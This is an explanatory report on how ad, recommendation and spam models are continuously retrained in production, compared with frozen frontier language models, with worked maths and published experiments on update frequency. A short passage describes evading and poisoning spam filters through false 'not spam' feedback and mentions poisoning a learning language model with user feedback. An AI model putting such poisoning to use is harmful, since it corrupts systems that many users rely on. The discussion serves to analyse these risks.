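# Continuously Updated Production Systems as a Precedent for AI That Keeps Learning

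## Systems that keep retraining and models that stay fixed

Continuous updating means repeatedly training a machine-learning model on new data while people are using it. Search engines have updated the models that choose advertisements this way for more than a decade, and so have the operators of recommendation feeds, spam filters and card-fraud detectors. Some of these models change daily, others hourly or every few minutes. By contrast, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and test a frontier language model, release it, and then usually leave it unchanged until the next version comes out. Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

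### One ad, from prediction to training example

Suppose someone types "running shoes" into a search engine on a phone. Several shops have offered to pay for a click on their ad, but the page has room for only one. The search engine earns money only if the person clicks, so it needs to estimate how likely a click is for each ad. An offer of $1 per click with a 5% chance of a click is worth about five cents per showing, while a $2 offer with a 1% chance is worth only about two cents.

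The estimate comes from a model. A very simple one stores a number, called a weight, for each fact it can use: the words of the query, the particular ad, the type of device. It adds up the weights of the facts that apply and turns the sum *s* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the weights for "running shoes", for this ad and for a phone are −1.2, −0.8 and −1.0, then *s* is −3 and *p* is about 4.7%. Running the trained model to answer a live request is called serving. It takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the weights.

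The ad appears, and the person clicks or doesn't. The model learns to predict this outcome, called the label, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The search engine stores the label and the facts it had when it made the prediction as one training example.

Training adjusts each weight used in the prediction by a small step size times the error (the label minus *p*). With a step size of 0.1, a click raises each of the three weights by about 0.095, and the next estimate for the same combination rises from 4.7% to 6.2%. A showing without a click lowers each weight by less than 0.005, which barely changes the estimate. About twenty showings without a click cancel out one click, which is the correct balance for an ad that people click about one time in twenty-one. Production models have far more weights and more complex arithmetic, but they go through the same cycle.

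A click usually comes within seconds, but no event marks the absence of a click, so the search engine has to decide how long to wait before it records a label of zero. If the label is a purchase, the wait can be days. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder reads a statement weeks later and complains. Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label. It limits freshness, which is how recent the serving model's training data is, and more computing power can't remove that limit.

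### How often the weights change

The slowest schedule is the occasional release, in which the developer ships a model and leaves its weights frozen for weeks or months.

In scheduled full retraining, the operator trains a new model from scratch at regular intervals, for example every night on the last ninety days of data. If the data stops at midnight and training and checks take six hours, the new model goes live at six in the morning, when its newest data is already six hours old. By the time its successor replaces it a day later, that data is thirty hours old. The method is wasteful because 89 of the ninety days were also in the previous night's run. But since each model starts from scratch, if last Tuesday's logs turn out to be corrupt, the operator can remove their effect by deleting them and retraining.

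Incremental training avoids the repetition. The operator loads the last checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and trains it only on data that has arrived since. An hour of clicks takes far less time to process than ninety days, so hourly updates become practical. But each version is still affected by the data used to train earlier ones, including any bad data, so deleting Tuesday's logs is no longer enough to fix the model. The operator has to return to Monday's checkpoint and train forward again without the bad data. Putting an earlier checkpoint back into the live system is called a rollback, and it is possible only if someone kept the checkpoint and knows which one was still good.

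Online learning goes further by adjusting the weights as examples arrive, in time order, instead of working through a fixed dataset. The model that answers users can still lag behind, because the new weights have to be copied from the training machines to the serving machines. The line between online learning and incremental training is blurry, because a system that trains on five-minute batches could reasonably be called either. An operator can also make small updates through the day and run a full retraining every so often to clear out accumulated errors. The term "continuous updating" covers all of these practices except the occasional release.

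### Why models go stale, and what updating lets in

Before 2020, someone searching for "masks" was quite likely to want a costume or a face treatment. By April of that year, most people searching for the word wanted protection from a virus. An ad model frozen before the change would have kept predicting the old click rate for costume shop ads. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A change in the inputs alone is not concept drift. More people search for ice skates in December than in June, but if they click on skate ads at the same rate, the old weights still predict clicks correctly.

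Drift is the main reason to keep updating, but updating creates a problem because the model helps produce the data it will next train on. Suppose a music app puts one song at the top of the screen. Some people play it because they like it, and others because it is at the top. The log records the plays but not the reasons, so the next version of the model ranks the song high again. Meanwhile, a song in two-hundredth place gets no plays, so no one can tell whether listeners would have enjoyed it. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Operators can weaken it through exploration, which means deliberately showing some options the model does not rank first to learn about them, though this makes some recommendations worse in the meantime.

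Spam filters also face deliberate attacks. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained filter misclassifies it, as when a spammer writes "fr3e pi11s" after noticing that the filter blocks "free pills". Poisoning means supplying training data or feedback meant to corrupt what the model learns. A spammer could do this by opening a thousand email accounts, sending the message to all of them and clicking "not spam" in each.

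These threats favor opposite update schedules. Fast retraining helps against evasion because the filter can learn the new spelling by the afternoon, but it also lets a thousand false labels reach everybody's filter just as quickly. A frozen filter may still be poisoned by false labels added before its release, but nobody can add more afterwards.

### How frontier language models get updated

Language models also have weights, in very large numbers, and training adjusts them by the same general process of predicting, comparing and correcting. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's answers are largely random. Over millions of sentences, small changes to the weights make plausible words such as "right" or "around" more likely. The label for each prediction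 is the word that came next in the text.

OpenAI lists the stages of development as preparing the data, pre-training, post-training, and then evaluation and improvement after deployment. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training makes the model useful and well behaved, often through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's behaviour and adjusts the weights to raise the score. For example, Elon Musk said on 10 November that the next model in his company's Grok series had finished pre-training and moved on to reinforcement learning, with a limited rollout to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

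OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. Chatbots and ad systems therefore both learn from their users, but a chatbot's developer ordinarily collects conversations, trains on a selection of them, evaluates the result and releases it as an update. A user's correction does not change the model that answers the next day.

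The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing ensures that people use the same model that was tested. The essay raises the concern that evaluations stop being valid once the model in use differs from the one tested.

Each Claude model ID, the name a customer's software uses to request a particular model, refers to one fixed set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind an existing ID and gives an improved version a new one. For some older models, Anthropic also offers a shorter alias that points to the most recent dated version, so software that uses the alias can receive different weights without any change on the customer's side. The systems around a model can also change while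 its weights stay the same. Anthropic mentions the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each word from the model's probabilities), and warns that changes to these occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. A user's impression that a model "feels different" this week is therefore not evidence that the model is learning.

That guarantee covers only Claude. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, for chat products in general, outsiders can see little about how often the underlying weights change.

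The gaps between releases have become short. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) described a run of new models that Anthropic and OpenAI shipped within weeks of each other in September, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and, a week later, GPT-6.1 Sol. The timing begins to resemble scheduled retraining, but release dates are a poor guide to how recent a model's training data is. A model released last week may rest on text that the developer collected many months before. The models in such a run also differ in size and price and do not simply replace one another.

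Developers keep the weights fixed partly for technical reasons. A neural network spreads what it has learned across all its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years, and *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that it still affects large language models. Developers reduce it by mixing old data in with the new, which is easier in a planned training run than during live service. Transformer also cautions against letting every piece of user feedback change the weights, because malicious users could then easily push the model towards racist output.

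### Weights, memories and retrieved documents

Many chatbots already appear to learn from their users, but the model's weights usually stay the same. When someone mentions a peanut allergy in March, the software saves a line of text in a database. When that person asks for a recipe in June, the software gives the model the saved line along with the question, and the model leaves out peanuts. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up web pages or files and gives them to the model with the question, works the same way.

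A saved memory affects one person's conversations, and deleting the line removes it. A change to the shared weights affects everyone who uses the model, including on subjects that may be unrelated to the example that caused it. An operator can delete a harmful document that retrieval brings up, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Going back to an earlier checkpoint works, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

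Some designs fall between systems that keep retraining and models that stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen base model, so a company can adapt the model to its own work and remove the addition later. Recommenders have long had something comparable in the embedding table, a large lookup table with one learned list of numbers for each user, item or other identifier. A listener's row is personal, like a chatbot's memory, but training produces it, and people can't read it as they would a saved note. Researchers who write about "continual learning" in language models sometimes count saved notes and new tools as learning too, but continuous updating refers only to changes in the weights.

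### Exceptions at the frontier

In early 2026 Lawfare wrote that computer scientists had worked on continual learning for years without making it robust enough to build into current large language models. As of December 2026, this is still broadly true of the flagship models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a near exception, a coding model at the software company Cursor that trains on users' live reactions, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

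Cursor announced in August 2026 that it was now part of SpaceX, a frontier developer whose AI arm makes the Grok models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported in July that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. This does not mean that Grok itself learns from live users between releases. Cursor describes gaining more computing power and building models jointly, and the staged development of Grok 4.8 looks like the usual cycle.

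Musk also caused some excitement in February by promising weekly improvements to a test version of Grok. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, took the promise to suggest continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. But weekly versions with release notes are just as consistent with a fast but ordinary release cycle, so the promise doesn't establish whether Grok learns continuously.

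### The question for the older systems

Transformer describes social media algorithms as "kind of" an existing case of AI that learns continuously. The qualifier is fair because an ad model outputs a single probability and soon receives a yes-or-no result, while a language model may write a page of advice whose results nobody ever reports. Still, drift, feedback loops and manipulation don't obviously depend on the output being a single number. Operators of the older systems have had to deal with all three over more than a decade of frequent updates, so their experience may be relevant to general models that learn after release.

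The evidence is uneven. Companies have described their own pipelines, mostly when they had a success to report, and some have run controlled comparisons of update schedules. Researchers have contributed theory and simulations, measurements of how models age, and field experiments on live platforms. Evidence about failures comes from records of attacks, incident reports, and interviews with the engineers who had to fix the problems.

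## How companies describe their ad and recommendation pipelines

ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, also sells recommendation technology to other businesses. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind that product. The system trains on people's actions as they arrive and sends new weights to the live service about once a minute. Google's engineers have published accounts of its search-ad models since 2013. Both companies follow much the same steps, but their engineers chose to tolerate different errors.

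A Monolith model has two kinds of weights. Most are in embedding tables, which have one row per user or item. The rest form a dense neural network, which computes a prediction from the rows relevant to a request. When someone watches a cooking video, training updates the dense network and the rows for that viewer and that video, but does not change the millions of other rows. Much of Monolith's design follows from this difference in how the two kinds of weights are updated.

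### Matching actions to requests

When the live service recommends a video, it logs the inputs the model used. If the viewer then taps "like", a different log records the tap. The two records can arrive in either order, so Monolith gives each request a unique key, and a program called the joiner pairs the records that share it. The joiner keeps recent requests in memory and moves older ones to disk, because a person may take days to buy something. Logging the inputs at the time of the recommendation keeps later events out of the training example. Those events could be included if the joiner looked up the viewer's history only when the purchase was recorded.

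Finished examples go into a queue, which the training machines read directly. Copies also accumulate in storage for when engineers change the model's design and have to train a new model on past data.

*Photon* (Ananthanarayanan, Basker and colleagues, 2013) describes in detail a similar joiner that Google built for ads, also called Photon. Each click carries the ID of the search it came from, and Photon uses that ID to copy the search's details into the click's record. Google bills advertisers from these records, so counting a click twice would overcharge the advertiser. To prevent this, Photon must enter the click's own ID in a shared registry before writing the joined record, and the registry rejects any ID it already holds. The registry keeps IDs for a set number of days. Photon discards clicks that arrive later than that because it can no longer tell whether they are duplicates. Google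 required Photon to join 99.9999% of events within a few seconds and all of them within a few hours.

Even a perfect joiner can't tell whether a missing click will arrive later. X's *improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019), written when the company was called Twitter, warns that treating every missing response as a "no" harms the model, so that people see more ads and advertisers pay more. Google's newer training system can return to an event the model has already learned from when that event gets a new label, according to Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring*. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model has already learned from the earlier label.

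### Training on fewer non-clicks

A million ad showings with a 1% click rate produce 10,000 clicks and 990,000 non-clicks. The non-clicks take up nearly all the computing time, and the model learns little from each one. Companies therefore keep every click and only a sample of the non-clicks. Keeping one non-click in ten leaves 99,000, so clicks make up 10,000 of 109,000 examples, or 9.2%. Without a correction, the model would predict a 9.2% click rate for ads that people click 1% of the time.

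Monolith makes the correction when it serves a prediction. The model computes its probability from a sum *s*, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a click. Throwing away nine-tenths of the non-clicks multiplies those odds by ten, so Monolith subtracts ln 10, about 2.3, from *s*. In the example, *s* falls from −2.29 to −4.60, and the probability returns to 1%.

Google corrects for the sampling during training instead. It counts each non-click it keeps ten times, so that on average the sample changes the model's weights as much as the full data would have. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, report that Google also drops some of the ads that were so low on the page that the person probably never saw them, and some of the examples the model already predicts well. Together these methods cut the data to less than a quarter of its original size without a significant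 loss of accuracy. Anil and colleagues advise against very low sampling rates, because training can become unstable when a few examples are each counted a very large number of times.

### One pass through the log

Google's search-ad model trains once on its logged examples, from oldest to newest, and then keeps training on new ones as they arrive. It always predicts events that come after the ones it has learned from, both during training and in live service.

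Kurian and colleagues describe an initial phase in which a new model catches up on many months of logged events in a couple of days, using 64 to 256 of Google's TPU chips. After that the model can learn only as fast as people use the service, so one to four chips are enough. Training then runs in periods of, for example, an hour. At the end of each period a controller makes every machine finish its outstanding work and stop, then saves a checkpoint. If anything fails during a period, the controller saves nothing, and training goes back to the previous checkpoint and repeats that period's data. This leaves machines idle some of the time, but no example gets lost or counted twice.

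Choosing a step size is hard when training never ends, because common schedules shrink the steps towards a planned finish. Google's solution in 2013 was to give each weight its own step size, which shrinks as that weight receives more updates.

### The update rule in Google's 2013 ad model

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) sets out the rule, called FTRL-Proximal, short for "follow the (proximally) regularized leader". Google's model at the time was simple, adding up one weight per fact, but it had billions of weights. In some versions, half of the distinct facts occurred only once among billions of examples. Google copied the model to many data centers, so useless weights took up memory in each one. FTRL-Proximal keeps a weight at exactly zero until there is enough evidence to move it, and weights of zero take up no space.

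For each fact, the training system stores two running numbers, *z* and *n*. When the fact applies to a new example, the system computes its weight *w*:

*w* = 0 if |*z*| ≤ λ₁; otherwise *w* = −(*z* − sgn(*z*)·λ₁) / ((β + √*n*)/α + λ₂)

Here sgn(*z*) is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of *z*. The engineers choose the other four constants. The threshold λ₁ sets how much evidence a weight needs before it leaves zero, and λ₂ pulls non-zero weights back towards zero. The step size depends on α, which scales every step, and β, which keeps the earliest steps from being too large. The system then makes its prediction *p*, observes the label *y* (1 for a click, 0 for none) and updates its two numbers:

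*g* = (*p* − *y*)·*x*

σ = (√(*n* + *g*²) − √*n*)/α

*z* becomes *z* + *g* − σ*w*, and *n* becomes *n* + *g*²

The fact's value, *x*, is 1 when a word is present. The gradient *g* is the prediction error, and *n* is the sum of its squares, so a fact with a long history has a large *n* and its weight moves slowly. The term σ*w* accounts for the shrinking step size. With λ₁ and λ₂ at zero, the procedure gives the same weights as ordinary step-by-step correction.

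Suppose the word "marathon" has appeared in twelve searches, with one click, and the model's other weights predicted a 5% chance of a click each time. Each of the eleven non-clicks added 0.05 to *z* and the click subtracted 0.95, so *z* is −0.4, while *n* is about 0.93. If λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the word's weight, *w*, is still zero. If a thirteenth search brings a second click, *z* becomes −1.35 and *n* about 1.83, so *w* becomes 0.35/4.71, or about 0.074. That weight alone would raise the next estimate from 5% to 5.4%.

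McMahan and colleagues compared this with a cruder method, which gave a fact a weight once it had appeared a certain number of times. To reach the same accuracy, the cruder method needed more than three times as many non-zero weights. Separate step sizes mattered even more, reducing the model's ranking error by 11.2% in a system where engineers considered 1% a large gain. Ranking error is one minus the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random click above a random non-click.

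### Scoring an example before learning from it

By 2022 Google had moved its search-ad model to a deep neural network, but still tested it with progressive validation, a method from the older system. The training system records the model's prediction for each example just before learning from it. If the model predicted a 4.7% chance of a click and the person clicked, the penalty for that prediction is −ln 0.047, or about 3.1. If the person didn't click, the penalty is about 0.05. Averaged hour by hour over millions of examples, these penalties measure how well the model predicts events it has never trained on, so engineers don't have to hold back any data for testing.

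The raw average can mislead because clicks are harder to predict where the click rate is near 50% than where it is near 2%, and the rate varies by country and time of day. McMahan and colleagues therefore compared each model with a baseline on exactly the same examples. They also broke the results down by country and topic, because a small overall gain can hide a loss in a particular country or topic.

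Ad models need calibrated probabilities as well as good ranking. A model is calibrated if, for example, people click about 5% of the ads for which it predicts 5%. A model that doubled every prediction would keep its AUC, which measures ranking, but its probabilities would be wrong. If a model predicted a 3% chance of a click when the true chance was 1%, a $2 bid per click would appear to be worth six cents instead of two, and would beat a $1 bid with a true 5% chance. Calibration matters even when only one ad is available, since Google may decide to show none. In 2013 the company adjusted the model's outputs with a correction curve fitted to observed click rates. Anil and colleagues built the correction into training, which more than halved the variation in errors across levels of predicted click rate.

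Neither method can check predictions for ads that never appear. When the model gives an irrelevant ad a low estimate, the ad isn't shown, so the log has no outcome to compare with the estimate. McMahan and colleagues concede that, because of this feedback loop, they can't offer theoretical guarantees of calibration without strong additional assumptions.

### The same training run, twice

Progressive validation can also miss differences between two models that score equally well. Anil and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design, settings and data, and found that their predictions for individual examples could differ by as much as 20% on average. For example, predictions of 4.5% and 5.5% for the same ad differ by 20% of their mean. Random starting weights, small numerical errors and the unpredictable order in which thousands of parallel operations finish all contribute to these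 differences.

In a live system the feedback loop can widen the difference, because the two models choose different ads and so collect different training data. An experimental model may look better than the current one, then lose its advantage when engineers retrain it for release. The problem also complicates recovery from corrupt data. If an operator deletes a bad day's data and retrains from scratch, the new model differs from the old one partly by chance, so the operator can't attribute every change to the deletion.

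Several obvious remedies failed, including starting both runs from the same initial weights. Averaging the predictions of three networks cut the difference between runs from 17% to 12%, but it added complexity and was less accurate than a single network that used the same amount of compute. Smoothing the function that each unit of the network applies to its input worked better. It brought the difference below 10% with one network and slightly improved accuracy.

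### Sending new weights to the live service

A production model at ByteDance is usually several terabytes. Copying all of it to the serving machines would strain the network, and those machines would need twice the memory to receive the new version while still running the old one. Monolith instead tracks which embedding rows training has changed since the last transfer and sends only those, about once a minute. The serving machines replace the rows without stopping.

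Liu and colleagues give an example of how much data an update transfers. A row of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up about 4 KB, so if 100,000 rows change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 MB. A complete copy of a two-terabyte model would be 5,000 times as large.

Monolith sends the dense network less often, once a day, at an hour when few people are using the service. Almost every training example affects the dense network, so its weights reflect an enormous number of people and change slowly. By contrast, the row for a video posted this morning may change a great deal after its first few hundred views.

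As a result, the model serving users combines rows from a minute ago with a dense network from last night, a combination that never existed on the training machines. Liu and colleagues report no conspicuous loss from the mismatch. They chose these intervals after tests in which more frequent updates gave better predictions. Transfers run on a schedule, and the published design doesn't include a quality test for new rows before they reach users. By contrast, language model developers normally test each new version before release.

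### What a failed server loses

Monolith spreads its training weights over many machines, any of which can fail. It saves a snapshot of each machine's weights every day, so a failed machine restarts with weights up to a day old. ByteDance's engineers had expected to need more frequent snapshots, but they found almost no loss of quality with daily ones and explain the result with some arithmetic.

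If a model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. If 15 million people use the service daily and their rows are spread evenly, each machine holds the rows of 15,000 people. A failure erases up to a day of learning about those people, who make up 0.1% of daily users. Averaged over the ten days, that is 0.01% of users per day. The dense network loses a day of changes to about a thousandth of its weights, which change slowly anyway.

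The calculation is sound when machines fail one at a time, but a power cut that takes out a whole data center would erase a day of learning for far more people. Snapshots also protect less against bad data than against broken hardware. If corrupt clicks enter the log, they can affect rows on every machine, and returning to last night's snapshot discards the day's learning for all 15 million users. Hourly checkpoints like Google's would limit that loss if someone noticed the problem quickly.

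### Ad generators that learn from live streams

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has extended continuous updating to models that work more like language models. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu et al., 2026) describes GR4AD, which serves more than 400 million users. Each ad has a short code of several tokens, derived mainly from its content. GR4AD generates the codes of the ads to show, token by token, much as a language model generates text, instead of scoring a list of ads one by one. It has 0.16 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

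GR4AD learns from two streams at once. The first consists of ads that people engaged with, and the generator learns to reproduce their codes. But the log has no results for ads that nobody saw, and exploration in the live service would cost money. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate reward model on the results of real showings. Away from the live service, the generator produces a wider range of ads, some partly at random, and the reward model estimates how much revenue each would bring. These scored ads are the second stream, and reinforcement learning uses them to make the more valuable ads more likely. The training signal for an unseen ad is another model's estimate, so if the reward model overrates some type of ad, the generator will learn to produce more of it.

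Xue and colleagues use two safeguards to keep this stable. The first gives more weight to imitating real behaviour when the generator and the reward model rank candidates very differently, and more to reinforcement learning when they agree. The second can hold the generator close to the predictions it made when it served a request. GR4AD drops the second safeguard when the current model has moved too far from those predictions, because using them then makes training unstable.

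TAGR, a newer Kuaishou system for ads in live shopping broadcasts, updates the reward model continuously as well. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it for ads that can change within minutes, as when a presenter puts down shoes and picks up a jacket. The system recomputes each ad's code every minute or so from the current scene and products. The set of possible tokens stays fixed, so the generator doesn't have to learn a new vocabulary each time.

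The generator and the reward model train on the same live data but have separate goals. For each request, the generator proposes 20 candidate ads and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. One score measures how similar a candidate is to the ad the person chose. The other comes from the reward model, which predicts whether the viewer will enter the broadcast and how much revenue the ad will bring. The reward model learns to predict entry from real viewers, but it learns to predict revenue from scores produced by Kuaishou's existing ranking system, so part of the generator's reward comes from a model trained to imitate another model.

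Ye and colleagues got better results when they trained the generator with reinforcement learning intermittently rather than continuously. With continuous reinforcement learning, the generator's error in predicting real behaviour swung up and down and settled at about 1.68. With short bursts 200 training steps apart and ordinary imitation in between, the error settled at 1.53 and training took a third as much compute.

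TAGR raised revenue by 16.1% over the older non-generative system in a trial of several weeks on a tenth of the traffic. GR4AD raised it by up to 4.2% over its predecessor. Neither figure isolates the value of learning live, because the new systems differed from the old ones in many other ways. In TAGR's step-by-step comparison, revenue was 13.5% higher before the engineers added reinforcement learning.

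### What the companies leave out

Almost all of these engineers worked for the company whose system they describe, and the company decided what they could publish. Most of the data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the main tests. The published record may also leave out abandoned systems, because a firm has little reason to write up a system it has switched off. If ten firms had tried updates every minute and seven had gone back to nightly retraining, the record could look much as it does now.

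Companies do report some failures. McMahan and colleagues devote a section to four ideas that didn't help, including dropout, a popular technique that randomly hides some of the inputs during training. But these ideas fell short in tests during development, and admitting that does a company little harm. Neither *Monolith* nor *On the Factory Floor* reports how many bad updates reached users or describes a live pipeline that the company abandoned.

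Kurian and colleagues disclose the most about daily operations. They acknowledge that a fault in one shared component can spread to many models, and that when other work interrupted a training period, the system saved its progress only 61% of the time. Over one week, models stopped by errors or missing data were waiting for about two and a half times as many chips as Google was using for active training. That total includes models in development as well as those serving ads, so it doesn't show how often a live model stopped learning.

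## Experiments on how often to update a model

ByteDance based its one-minute updates on two experiments, one that replayed old advertising data and one that split live traffic between two versions of a model. More frequent updates performed better in both, but the gain was very small in the replay and very large in the live test.

### Replaying a week of ad clicks

A replay experiment feeds a model old data in the order it arrived. Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of ads and clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and cut the last two into slices. For each slice, they copied the latest weights to a serving model, recorded its predictions for that slice, and only then trained on the slice, as in progressive validation. The serving model received new weights about every five hours with ten slices, every hour with fifty,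 and every half hour with a hundred. A comparison model kept its weights from the end of day five.

| Time between updates | Average AUC with updates | Average AUC without updates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of the largest gain. Moving from five hours to one took five times as many updates and added 0.12 points. Moving to half an hour doubled the number of updates and added only 0.02. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as computing costs and reliability allow, but their replays didn't test intervals shorter than half an hour, and the gains had nearly levelled off by then.

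The replay also leaves out some difficulties of live service. Every label is available as soon as its slice ends, and training takes no time. Another system had already chosen the ads in the log, so the model's predictions couldn't affect the data it trained on next.

### Live tests

In the live test, Liu and colleagues compared online training with batch training on one of ByteDance's ad models for seven days. They report that online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% on each day, about 16% on average. In the replay, the largest gain was less than 0.5% of the frozen model's AUC. A 16% gain would have raised the frozen model's AUC from 79.4% to about 92%.

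The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, and it doesn't give the AUC of either live model or the age of the batch model's data. ByteDance's ads may change much faster than Criteo's did, or the batch model's data may have been much more than two days old. The percentages may also count only the part of AUC above 50%, the score from random guessing. On that scale, a 16% gain would raise a model's AUC from 70% to 73.2%. And since each version picked its own ads, the two AUC figures may come from different sets of ads. Online training did better on all seven days, which is good evidence that it helped, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

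Facebook had reported a much smaller benefit eight years earlier. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) examined several choices in an ad system with more than 750 million daily users, including how to handle data freshness. The best handling of freshness improved predictions slightly, but much less than adding one informative input or choosing the right kind of model. For example, combining decision trees with logistic regression gained more than 3% over either method alone. The engineers added that even small improvements matter at Facebook's scale.

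A newer live test better isolates the effect of updating. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning with clicks as the reward consistently raised the click-through rate. A separate thirty-day test of the whole design found a 10.31% increase in orders, but that increase can't be credited to the daily updates.

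### An hour without updates

Copying new weights to the serving machines also takes time. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a fast commercial network takes more than 26 minutes. In one ByteDance system, more than a tenth of the embedding weights changed every ten minutes. A 200-terabyte model changing at that rate would fall further behind with each transfer.

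The LiveUpdate system avoids most transfers by training on the serving machines, whose processors were at most about 20% busy. It leaves the main embedding table frozen and learns a small correction with LoRA. If each row of the table has 16 numbers, the correction might need only four per row, plus a small grid shared by all rows that expands those four into 16. This works because most changes follow a few common patterns. In tables built from Criteo data, three to six patterns accounted for 80% of the variation. LiveUpdate also drops corrections for rows that rarely change, which keeps the extra memory to about 2% of the table's size. It trains on the last ten minutes of requests and takes a full update from the main training machines every hour.

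Yu and colleagues started every method from the same checkpoint, updated the model every ten minutes and averaged the AUC over an hour. Their baseline was the standard practice of sending all changed weights.

| Method | Avazu ads | Criteo ads | ByteDance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | −0.19% | −2.24% | −1.29% |
| Sending only the largest 5% of changes | −0.05% | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| LiveUpdate | +0.09% | +0.20% | +0.12% |

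Accuracy fell quickly while the weights stayed fixed and recovered sharply after an update. In a two-hour run on ByteDance's data, LiveUpdate's lead over the baseline began to shrink after 45 minutes as small errors built up, then widened again after the full update at 60 minutes.

The loss on Criteo data is surprisingly large. Without updates, Yu and colleagues' model lost 2.24% within an hour, while the frozen model in Liu and colleagues' replay trailed by an average of less than 0.4 points over two days. The starting models may explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues used a checkpoint from the first day, whereas Liu and colleagues trained for five days before the comparison began. A model that has seen little data can improve with almost any additional data, recent or not.

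Freshness doesn't explain all of LiveUpdate's lead either. In the two-hour run, Yu and colleagues ignored transfer times, so the baseline received its updates just as promptly, but LiveUpdate still did better most of the time. Perhaps restricting the correction to a few patterns filtered out some noise, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### Old weights and old inputs

A recommender can sometimes respond to a change without new weights. If someone starts looking at tents, a model that takes recent clicks as an input can recommend sleeping bags using a connection it learned months ago.

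*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports separate tests of old weights and old inputs at Yandex, a Russian search company. The model compresses thousands of a person's past actions into a stored summary. Using a summary that was five days out of date reduced the model's advantage over the existing system by 0.38 points, while using weights that were six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. The version that Yandex deployed had an advantage of 11.7 points.

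Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries quickly. But their test compared weights that were six months old with summaries that were five days old, a delay about 36 times as long. Per day of delay, the old summaries reduced performance by about 0.08 points and the old weights by about 0.02. The test gives a good reason not to leave weights unchanged for six months, but it doesn't show that a one-day delay in retraining is worse than a one-day delay in refreshing summaries.

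In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) tested one checkpoint of an ad model on days that began between zero and four days after its training data ended. They kept the inputs up to date, so only the weights were stale. The model's lead over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. In the main comparison that lead was about 0.8%, so a week's delay would erase more than two-fifths of it if the decline continued at the same rate. The operator now trains the model daily on the latest three days of outcomes. Ploshkin and colleagues expect more frequent updates to help further but didn't test any.

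Retail forecasting models can be retrained much less often. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval for predicting sales was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten weeks on another. Forecasts that included a range of likely outcomes needed more frequent retraining, about every two weeks on the first dataset and every four on the second. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that retraining less often preserved accuracy and kept forecasts stable, and it estimates that this could cut computing costs by up to 75%. Forecasting models have less need for new weights because they commonly take recent sales as an input and because a shop's range of products changes more slowly than the videos on a social media app.

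### New items, changed tastes or more data

X says its ad models go out of date quickly because of new ads, new users and changes in the audience. But an updated model has usually been trained on more data as well as newer data, so an improvement after an update isn't by itself evidence that the world changed.

By the end of the Criteo replay, the updated model had learned from almost seven days of data and the frozen one from five, so the quantity of data could explain part of the gap between them. Quantity is a poor explanation for the gap between the models updated every five hours and every half hour. Both learned from the same stream, and the slower one was on average only about two hours further behind, or roughly 1.5% of the data, but its AUC was still 0.14 points lower. Ploshkin and colleagues' test rules out quantity more directly, because the same checkpoint did worse on later days.

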